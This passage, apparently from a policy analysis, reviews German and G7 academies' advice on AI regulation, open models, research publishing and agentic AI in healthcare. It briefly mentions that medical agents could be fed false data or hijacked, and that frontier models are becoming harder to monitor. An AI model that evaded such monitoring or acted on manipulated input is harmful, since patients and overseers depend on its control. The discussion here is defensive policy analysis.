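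How strict this is depends on what "formal" means. In computer science, a formal guarantee is normally a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Nobody can supply such a proof for the general behaviour of a large language model, so in this sense the academies were asking governments to keep the most capable models off the market. But in the next sentence of the statement they mention verification, testing and monitoring, which developers can do, so they may have meant "formal" more loosely. The academies did not specify which meaning they intended.

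The other proposals include:

- Governments should promote legally enforced standards for AI-generated content, and platforms should consider systems that record where content came from.
- Copyright law needs an overhaul, through legislation, self-regulation by industry and independent oversight.
- More countries should get access to high-performance computers, and governments should set up joint research hubs.
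- Governments should consider incentives for AI that meets unmet needs, as opposed to AI that merely replaces people in their jobs.
- Autonomous weapons require quick action. The statement describes both a ban and strict regulation without choosing between them.

In April 2024 the Leopoldina's president signed a warning about human control over AI. Six months later the academy published a discussion paper that called the end of humanity through AI a "pseudo debate". Losing control of a system is a broader and less extreme worry than extinction, and the paper represented only its three authors' views. But a minister who read both documents would have struggled to tell how seriously the Leopoldina took the problem. The academy's web pages on AI don't make this clearer, because their summary of the G7 academies' advice covers data protection, labelling and cooperation with companies but omits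 the safety guarantees.

The G7 academies addressed AI again before the 2025 summit in Canada. *Advanced Technologies and Data Security*, dated 12 May 2025, contains proposals on international regulation, the fair use of personal data and open-source tools. It also proposes a "CERN for AI", a shared research centre modelled on the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

### Where the two lines of advice conflict

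The platform's experts and the G7 academies both want binding rules, transparent training data and more public computing power. Their views on who should build models differ mainly in scale. Löser and Tresp had in mind European start-ups and publicly or privately funded projects that would make German industry less dependent, and the academies had in mind research centres shared between governments.

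Löser and Tresp disagree with the Leopoldina and its G7 partners about open models. Löser and Tresp see an open model as the way out of dependence, because companies can adapt it cheaply to their own needs and to European law. Their one reservation is that when a large foreign company releases an open model, outside developers improve it for free, and the company can then put their ideas into its closed products. The Leopoldina and its G7 partners favour open data sets, provided they are well curated and free of copyright problems. They are more cautious about large open models, because researchers and small developers get much of the benefit while the public bears the risk of misuse. They therefore say that governments should decide under democratic oversight whether developers may release powerful models openly, and that every copy of an open model should meet the same safety rules as a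 closed one.

The argument for the industry-minded view is that dependence on foreign providers is already causing harm, while many of the dangers of open models are still hypothetical. A foreign provider can raise its prices, change its terms or neglect the German language. Strict obligations also burden small companies most, and if those companies give up, the market is left to the same few providers whose power worries Heesen. Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher in Göttingen and platform member, argues in the progress report that a superintelligence intent on destroying humanity is unlikely. She sees the danger in the power AI gives to a few, and in how hard AI is to predict and control.

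The argument for precaution is that nobody can recall an open model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it, whereas a company can withdraw or repair a closed model that turns out to be dangerous. The developer who decides on the release also suffers few of the consequences if it goes wrong. It therefore makes sense to demand evidence of safety before release, even if this causes some delay.

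The case for precaution is weak for the model that Löser and Tresp proposed, because a German system on the level of ChatGPT 3.5 would have added little to what criminals could already get elsewhere. That case becomes much stronger as open models grow more capable, so a threshold based on capability would settle most of the dispute. It would not settle the academies' demand about copies. A medium-sized company that adapts an open model behind its own firewall is running such a copy, and it would have to meet rules written for companies like OpenAI.

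### The AI roadmap and the delayed law

The coalition agreement of May 2025 promised an innovation-friendly AI Act, which is closer to Apachiţe's concerns than to those of the G7 academies. The government then made AI one of six key technologies in its High-Tech Agenda, whose AI roadmap has 25 milestones and 27 packages of measures. The government wants AI to generate a tenth of Germany's economic output by 2030. It also plans an "AI gigafactory" (a very large computing centre) and AI systems for particular industries.

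The platform's steering committee discussed the roadmap with Bär on 22 June 2026 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026). Eckert urged the government to consider early how the measures depend on one another. Other members asked for funding that can keep up with the technology and raised the effects on jobs and sustainability. Susanne Boll, who leads the innovation group with Apachiţe, said that Germany still trailed its competitors in private AI investment and new AI companies. Small and medium-sized firms produce almost half of Germany's economic output, yet few used AI on a large scale.

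Security received more attention in 2026 than in 2023. Löser and Tresp had described research on the first AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, as only beginning. At the 2026 meeting, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a security researcher from Darmstadt, warned that agents could automate cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, and members wanted the platform to address these risks more clearly.

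It is hard to say whether any of this advice changed policy. In the 2025 progress report, Eckert called for investment in specialised AI. The roadmap includes such investment, but many others in German industry also wanted it. The roadmap already existed when the committee met, so its members could influence only how the government carried it out.

The AI Act has been taking effect in stages, with the bans applying from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Germany missed the deadline that August for naming its supervisory authorities. The government's draft law gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy. The duties for most high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring,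 and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay would give manufacturers time to sort out their documentation, but someone whose loan application a bank's software rejects could wait up to 16 months longer for the risk analysis and human control that the Act prescribes.

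## Advice on AI in research and medicine

Many of the Leopoldina's members use AI tools at work, and when they write about AI in research and medicine they sound more hopeful than the academy's 2024 discussion paper on generative AI. The academy is strictest about the use of AI in its own texts.

### Rules for the academy's own authors

In December 2023, the Leopoldina (2023) issued rules for using large language models in work on its publications. The rules cover everything the academy publishes, and it also asks its reviewers, applicants and contractors to follow them. Authors may use a model to correct, polish or translate a text, or to check it for inconsistencies. They may not use one to generate passages, figures, tables or references from a prompt, or name a model as an author.

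Authors must also label and document any help from a model in producing text, figures or other content. This is hard to reconcile with the ban. If an author has a model turn her notes into a paragraph and then rewrites half of it, the ban seems to forbid the result, while the labelling rule seems to allow it. The academy gives an email address for unclear cases. Authors remain fully responsible for the content, for copyright, for citing sources and for the consequences of uploading personal or sensitive data to a model's server.

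Translation is one of the permitted uses, and a press release the academy published in December 2026 included a note that AI had helped with the English version. Translation is riskier than it looks, because a small error by a human or machine translator can change a claim, as happened in the English edition of the 2024 discussion paper.

The Presidium is supposed to review the rules regularly because the technology changes fast. The rules depend on authors' honesty, since an editor often can't tell whether a model wrote a paragraph.

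### What AI does in the laboratory

The Leopoldina's *Artificial intelligence in research*, a web page from September 2025, opens with a labelled answer from one of OpenAI's models, which said that humanity still needs science. The rest surveys the disciplines. Its most striking example is a "virtual laboratory" at Stanford University, where several AI agents with different specialities discuss a problem much as a research group would. Human scientists guide them, check the results and step in if the discussion goes wrong. The team designed 92 nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, against the coronavirus. Two worked better than earlier nanobodies against recent variants and still worked against the original virus.

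According to the academy, the step from assistants that answer questions to agents that prepare and carry out actions is a significant turning point. It also says that people must make sure such agents do not escape human control. Readers of the 2024 discussion paper, with its list of "pseudo debates", might have expected a less serious treatment of the subject.

Weather services now run AI models alongside conventional models that calculate the physics of the atmosphere. The AI models need far less computing time and do better on several important measures, but they were trained on past weather, and it is unclear how well they will forecast in a warmer climate. In Stockholm, researchers are training software to read the shorthand in which Astrid Lindgren drafted her children's books, with help from retired stenographers. Biologists often have only small data sets and need results they can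 trace, which makes biology a hard test for AI methods.

In medical imaging, the academy singles out nnU-Net, a free program by the biotechnologist Fabian Isensee that outlines organs or tumours in scans. Hospitals can adapt it to different organs without specialist knowledge of AI. The academy also sees great potential for explainable AI in diagnosis, and is more hopeful about it than it was in its 2024 discussion paper.

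### The 2025 Annual Assembly

The Leopoldina devoted its Annual Assembly in Halle on 25 and 26 September 2025 to AI. Thomas Lengauer, of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, and Klaus-Robert Müller, of the Technical University of Berlin, put the programme together. Lengauer said in a Leopoldina interview before the event, *Between the poles of depth of analysis and speed of reaction*, that ChatGPT and AlphaFold had given him the idea. He had worked on predicting protein structures himself, and said that even months before AlphaFold he would not have expected to live to see the problem solved.

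Müller was impressed that AI could produce new knowledge in fields such as quantum chemistry and mathematics. But he denied that it was outsmarting people and called such systems supporting tools that mathematicians could use to find better proofs.

The computer scientist Cordelia Schmid gave the keynote lecture, according to the Leopoldina. Speakers on the second day covered subjects including robotics, weather forecasting, and the effects of AI and social media on democracy. In the public panel discussion, participants considered which kinds of intellectual work people should keep doing themselves. Nadja Klein, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argued for using AI to fit teaching to individual students, according to the Leopoldina's annual report.

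In her opening speech, *Begrüßung und Ansprache der Präsidentin*, Rockenbach (2025) described a public debate with two extremes, the fear that an uncontrollable AI will subjugate humanity and the almost religious hope of merging with machines. Between these extremes, she considered it justified to fear that global technology companies could use manipulative algorithms to erode democracy. She said an academy's job is to establish what research and applications have actually achieved and to look ahead from there as realistically as possible.

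She gave the academy three questions: how AI can help people cope with complexity and uncertainty, how to teach potential users what it is good for, and what limits on its use the academy should suggest to lawmakers. She answered mostly with examples of what she called AI's ambivalence. Software that detects hate speech and bullying, for instance, also gives the operators of social networks more insight into each user's behaviour. This is true, but it doesn't show a lawmaker what limits to set, and she proposed none herself.

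Rockenbach said Germany risks falling further behind the United States and China, partly because its universities and companies work together less on AI than in other fields. She also said that outstanding basic researchers are leaving for rich technology companies earlier and earlier in their careers. She recommended investing in regional networks in which universities, research institutes and companies cooperate closely but keep their separate roles.

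On whether the Leopoldina can keep up with AI, Müller said in the interview that reflection does not get better by being fast. Lengauer felt the tension between speed and reflection more, but he did not believe that AI put the academy under the kind of time pressure it had faced in the pandemic. As co-chair of a joint committee of the Leopoldina and the German Research Foundation, Lengauer (2022) presented the dual-use problem, that useful research can also serve harmful ends, in *Gemeinsamer Ausschuss zum Umgang mit sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung in Deutschland*. The Senate elected him one of the Leopoldina's four vice-presidents on the opening day of the assembly.

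### Fabricated papers and automated checks

On 2 December 2026 the Leopoldina published a report on reforming scientific publishing. The evolutionary biologist Diethard Tautz was the working group's spokesperson. The academy's *The Future of Scientific Publishing* lists other members including the physicist Eberhard Bodenschatz, the biochemist Johannes Buchner, Konrad Förstner of a Cologne information centre for the life sciences, and Renko Geffarth of the academy's editorial office.

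The Leopoldina's *Return control to science* (2026) is mostly about publishers' profits and the pressure to publish, but it also argues that AI is making existing abuses worse. It describes how "paper mills" use AI to mass-produce articles that look scientific, put them through a sham quality check and place them in dubious journals. The mills then sell the authorship to researchers who need publications for their careers. AI also makes it easier to exaggerate or manipulate real findings.

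Tautz and his colleagues also recommend using AI to detect fabricated papers. They add that this requires transparent rules, which scientists themselves should set and oversee. An invented example shows why. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 submitted papers are fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest papers. It would flag 180 fakes and 490 honest papers, so almost three out of four flagged papers would be honest. Rejecting every flagged paper would do a lot of damage, but a journal could still use the detector to decide which authors to ask for their raw data.

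The group also suggests that reviewers let AI check whether a manuscript meets formal criteria, which would leave them more time for the science. This fits the Leopoldina's own rules, which allow the use of language models to look for inconsistencies. But the Leopoldina also warns in those rules that a reviewer who uploads an unpublished manuscript to a company's server may expose sensitive data.

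The most durable recommendation, which has little to do with AI, is that universities should not require doctoral students to have a minimum number of publications before submitting a thesis, and that appointment committees should stop judging candidates by how many papers they have published. If researchers no longer needed long publication lists, paper mills would lose many of their customers, however good their software became.

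### An agent in the emergency department

The academy moved faster on medicine. Its focus group on medicine discussed agentic AI with outside experts in January 2026, and the Leopoldina published the resulting seven-page policy brief by June. *Agentische KI im Gesundheitssystem* (2026), the eighth in the series "Leopoldina Fokus", argues that Germany should prepare for AI agents in healthcare now. It cites staff shortages, an ageing population, heavy paperwork and growing dependence on technology companies outside Europe.

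Conventional medical AI reacts to an input and gives advice, for example by marking a suspicious spot on a scan. An agent can also make decisions and act on them. It usually combines a large language model with access to other software, and according to the brief it typically works in four steps:

1. A user gives the agent an overall goal.
2. The agent analyses the goal and breaks it down into smaller steps.
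3. It carries out the steps, using other programs where it needs them.
4. If something goes wrong, it recognises the problem and changes the plan, or in special cases hands the matter over to medical staff.

The brief's main example is a patient who arrives in the emergency department with a suspected heart attack. Staff record an electrocardiogram and take blood. Conventional AI would recognise the heart attack from the data and estimate the risk, and the doctors and nurses would organise everything else. An agent would also alert the right team, check its availability and suggest a treatment that follows medical guidelines. Meanwhile, it would write up the findings and monitor the patient's vital signs for complications. After the emergency, it would coordinate check-ups, medication changes and rehabilitation in consultation with the doctor. If the patient's condition changed significantly,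 it would prepare a new treatment plan for the doctor to approve.

A second example, about a woman with newly diagnosed breast cancer, follows the same pattern over a longer period. The agent draws up a treatment and monitoring plan, arranges the preliminary examinations in the right order, and tracks laboratory results and side effects.

In both cases the doctor approves changes to the treatment. This protects against bad proposals, but not against problems the agent fails to notice. If the agent misses a complication or alerts the wrong team, no proposal reaches the doctor. The fourth step has the same weakness, because an agent can only hand over a problem it has recognised. A hospital would need an independent check, such as the ordinary alarms on its monitors, to catch these errors.

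According to the brief, linking care, administration and purchasing through AI should make hospitals considerably more efficient. It says this could save money without cutting services while improving care, but it gives no figure. Both examples describe what an agent could do, not reports from a hospital that uses one.

### Responsibility, skills and attacks

The Leopoldina's brief leaves it to lawyers and lawmakers to settle who is responsible when an AI agent draws the wrong conclusion, but it says people should keep control of medical processes. It also notes that this conflicts with the reason for buying the agent, which is to make up for skills that are in short supply, because staff are still meant to take responsibility for the agent's decisions. A junior doctor who relies on an agent at night because no cardiologist is available is poorly placed to overrule it.

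Staff who hand over certain tasks completely may lose the ability to do them over time, which the brief calls "deskilling". It recommends better training and more research on how people and AI work together in hospitals, since staff may trust an AI agent too much or reject useful help.

The brief also treats transparency as a central condition for responsibility and trust. Yet it recommends systems that usually run on large language models, while the Leopoldina's 2024 discussion paper advised choosing simpler models where an explanation is essential. The brief does not address this conflict, and none of the discussion paper's three authors worked on the brief. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes the conflict more pressing.

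Agents also give attackers more targets. Someone could feed an agent false data, take it over or interfere with the messages between AI systems. In a conventional system, a doctor has to accept a manipulated result before it can affect the patient, whereas an agent with access to clinical records and other software may already have acted on it. The paper therefore calls for new security measures beyond ordinary IT security, but does not describe any.

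### What the brief recommends, and who wrote it

The brief recommends that the federal government make specialised medical AI a strategic priority in its High-Tech Agenda. Developers would train foundation models on large amounts of data from medicine or one of its branches, then build agents on top of them. Regional centres would bring together experts in medicine, computer science and data science to get such systems into use quickly. The brief also calls for partnerships between university hospitals and industry, digital infrastructure that does not depend on providers outside Europe, and early venture capital. It doesn't specify how many centres Germany needs or what they would cost.

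The brief recommends simpler and more uniform data rules across the Länder, the federal government and the EU. It says lawmakers should clarify which data an AI agent may access and who is legally bound by the agent's actions, and that people must have the final say, especially on medically relevant decisions. It also calls for practical guidelines for hospitals and developers and opposes additional complex approval procedures.

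It says supervisory authorities should advise innovators as well as police them. Such advice could spare a hospital months of uncertainty, but an official who has helped design a system may find it harder to object later.

The focus group has eight members, all from university medicine or cancer research:

- Michael Baumann of the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg
- Jutta Gärtner and Claudia Wiesemann from Göttingen
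- Michael Hallek and Thomas Krieg from Cologne
- Heyo Kroemer of the Charité in Berlin
- Robert Thimme from Freiburg
- Barbara Wollenberg from Munich

Five outside experts joined them. Dirk Heckmann is a professor of law in Munich, Frederick Klauschen is a pathologist there, and Daniel Rückert works on AI at the Technical University of Munich. Alexander Meyer heads work on medical AI at the Charité, and Roland Schwarz is a computational cancer biologist in Cologne. The list includes no representative of nurses or patients, although agents would change how nurses work and how patients are treated.

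The brief discloses that Klauschen co-founded and advises Aignostics, which develops AI for diagnosis in pathology, and that Meyer founded and runs Ascléa, which develops and sells software and AI for healthcare. This is more informative than the usual note that authors had to declare their interests. But the Leopoldina's rules on conflicts of interest exclude people whose finances the advice affects. The brief comes close to such a case because it asks for venture capital and support for start-ups in medical AI, and it does not explain why disclosure was enough.

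### The Bavarian Academy's parallel work

The Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities, one of the eight regional academies in the Academies' Union, set up a working group on AI in medicine in 2023. The group published a paper on the European Health Data Space in 2024, one on the quality and standardisation of clinical data in 2025, and one on European perspectives on big data in healthcare in 2026. It summed up its work in October 2026 in *KI-Anwendungen für medizinische Forschung, Diagnostik und Therapien in Bayern*. The academy's paper does not represent the Union's position.

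The white paper describes current uses of AI in Bavaria, including imaging, cancer diagnosis and surgery, and has an appendix on local start-ups. Its account of agentic AI is more practical than the Leopoldina's. Virtual assistants might record a patient's symptoms in a structured form for the doctor, or arrange appointments. Other tools could translate a doctor's letter into plain language or warn against combining two drugs. Mistakes in such tasks can still harm patients, but staff can check the results more easily than they can supervise an agent that runs a whole course of treatment.

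The Bayerische Akademie der Wissenschaften's *White Paper der Ad hoc-Arbeitsgruppe „KI in der Medizin“* gives politicians concrete recommendations for keeping Bavarian research internationally competitive and improving care, according to Markus Schwaiger, the academy's president and one of the paper's 13 authors. The group set out to promote AI in medicine, but it also discussed the risks to patients' privacy and to their trust in doctors.

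Three of the five outside experts on the Leopoldina's brief, Heckmann, Klauschen and Rückert, also co-wrote the Munich white paper. The two academies' support for medical AI should therefore not count as two independent opinions.

### Does Germany put data protection before health?

The most contentious claim in the Leopoldina's brief is that Germany structurally gives data protection priority over the protection of health. The brief presents this as its own view, arguing that German authorities often interpret the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more strictly than those elsewhere, and that practice varies from one authority to another. It adds that in some situations, patients may face a greater risk from the worse care that results when data goes unused than from a leak or misuse.

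The argument has some force, because a model trained on data from few patients with a rare disease, or few from poorer groups, is likely to work badly for them. Developers can only correct this with large and representative data sets, so a patient who keeps her data private may make the system slightly worse for others like her. The brief says that science cannot resolve this conflict between privacy and fair access to good care and that politicians have to decide it, but it takes a side in the next sentence.

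The paper describes no case in which a patient was harmed because data protection kept a hospital from using data. According to the paper, the GDPR also regulates the flow of data as well as its protection, and good technical design can often reconcile the two. Since 2024, Germany's Health Data Use Act has allowed hospitals, under certain conditions, to do research with treatment data they already hold without asking each patient for consent. The complaint that authorities apply the rules inconsistently is therefore more convincing than the claim that Germany ranks privacy above health.

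Besides data protection, a lack of interoperability also hinders the use of health data. Interoperability is the ability of different computer systems to exchange data and interpret it, and a group around Sylvia Thun and Rückert concentrated on it in a companion paper from June 2026. If two hospitals store the same blood test in incompatible formats, for example, looser privacy rules won't solve the problem. The Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Leopoldina fordert intensivere Generierung und Nutzung von Gesundheitsdaten* (2026) reported the group's view that medicine needs reliable data that users can link and use safely. The European Health Data Space, in force since 2025, is supposed to make this possible across the EU by the end of the decade, and the German government was drafting a law to implement it.

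Privacy can also serve health. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may not mention an addiction, a mental illness or an infection, so the doctor and the agent both lack the most important data.
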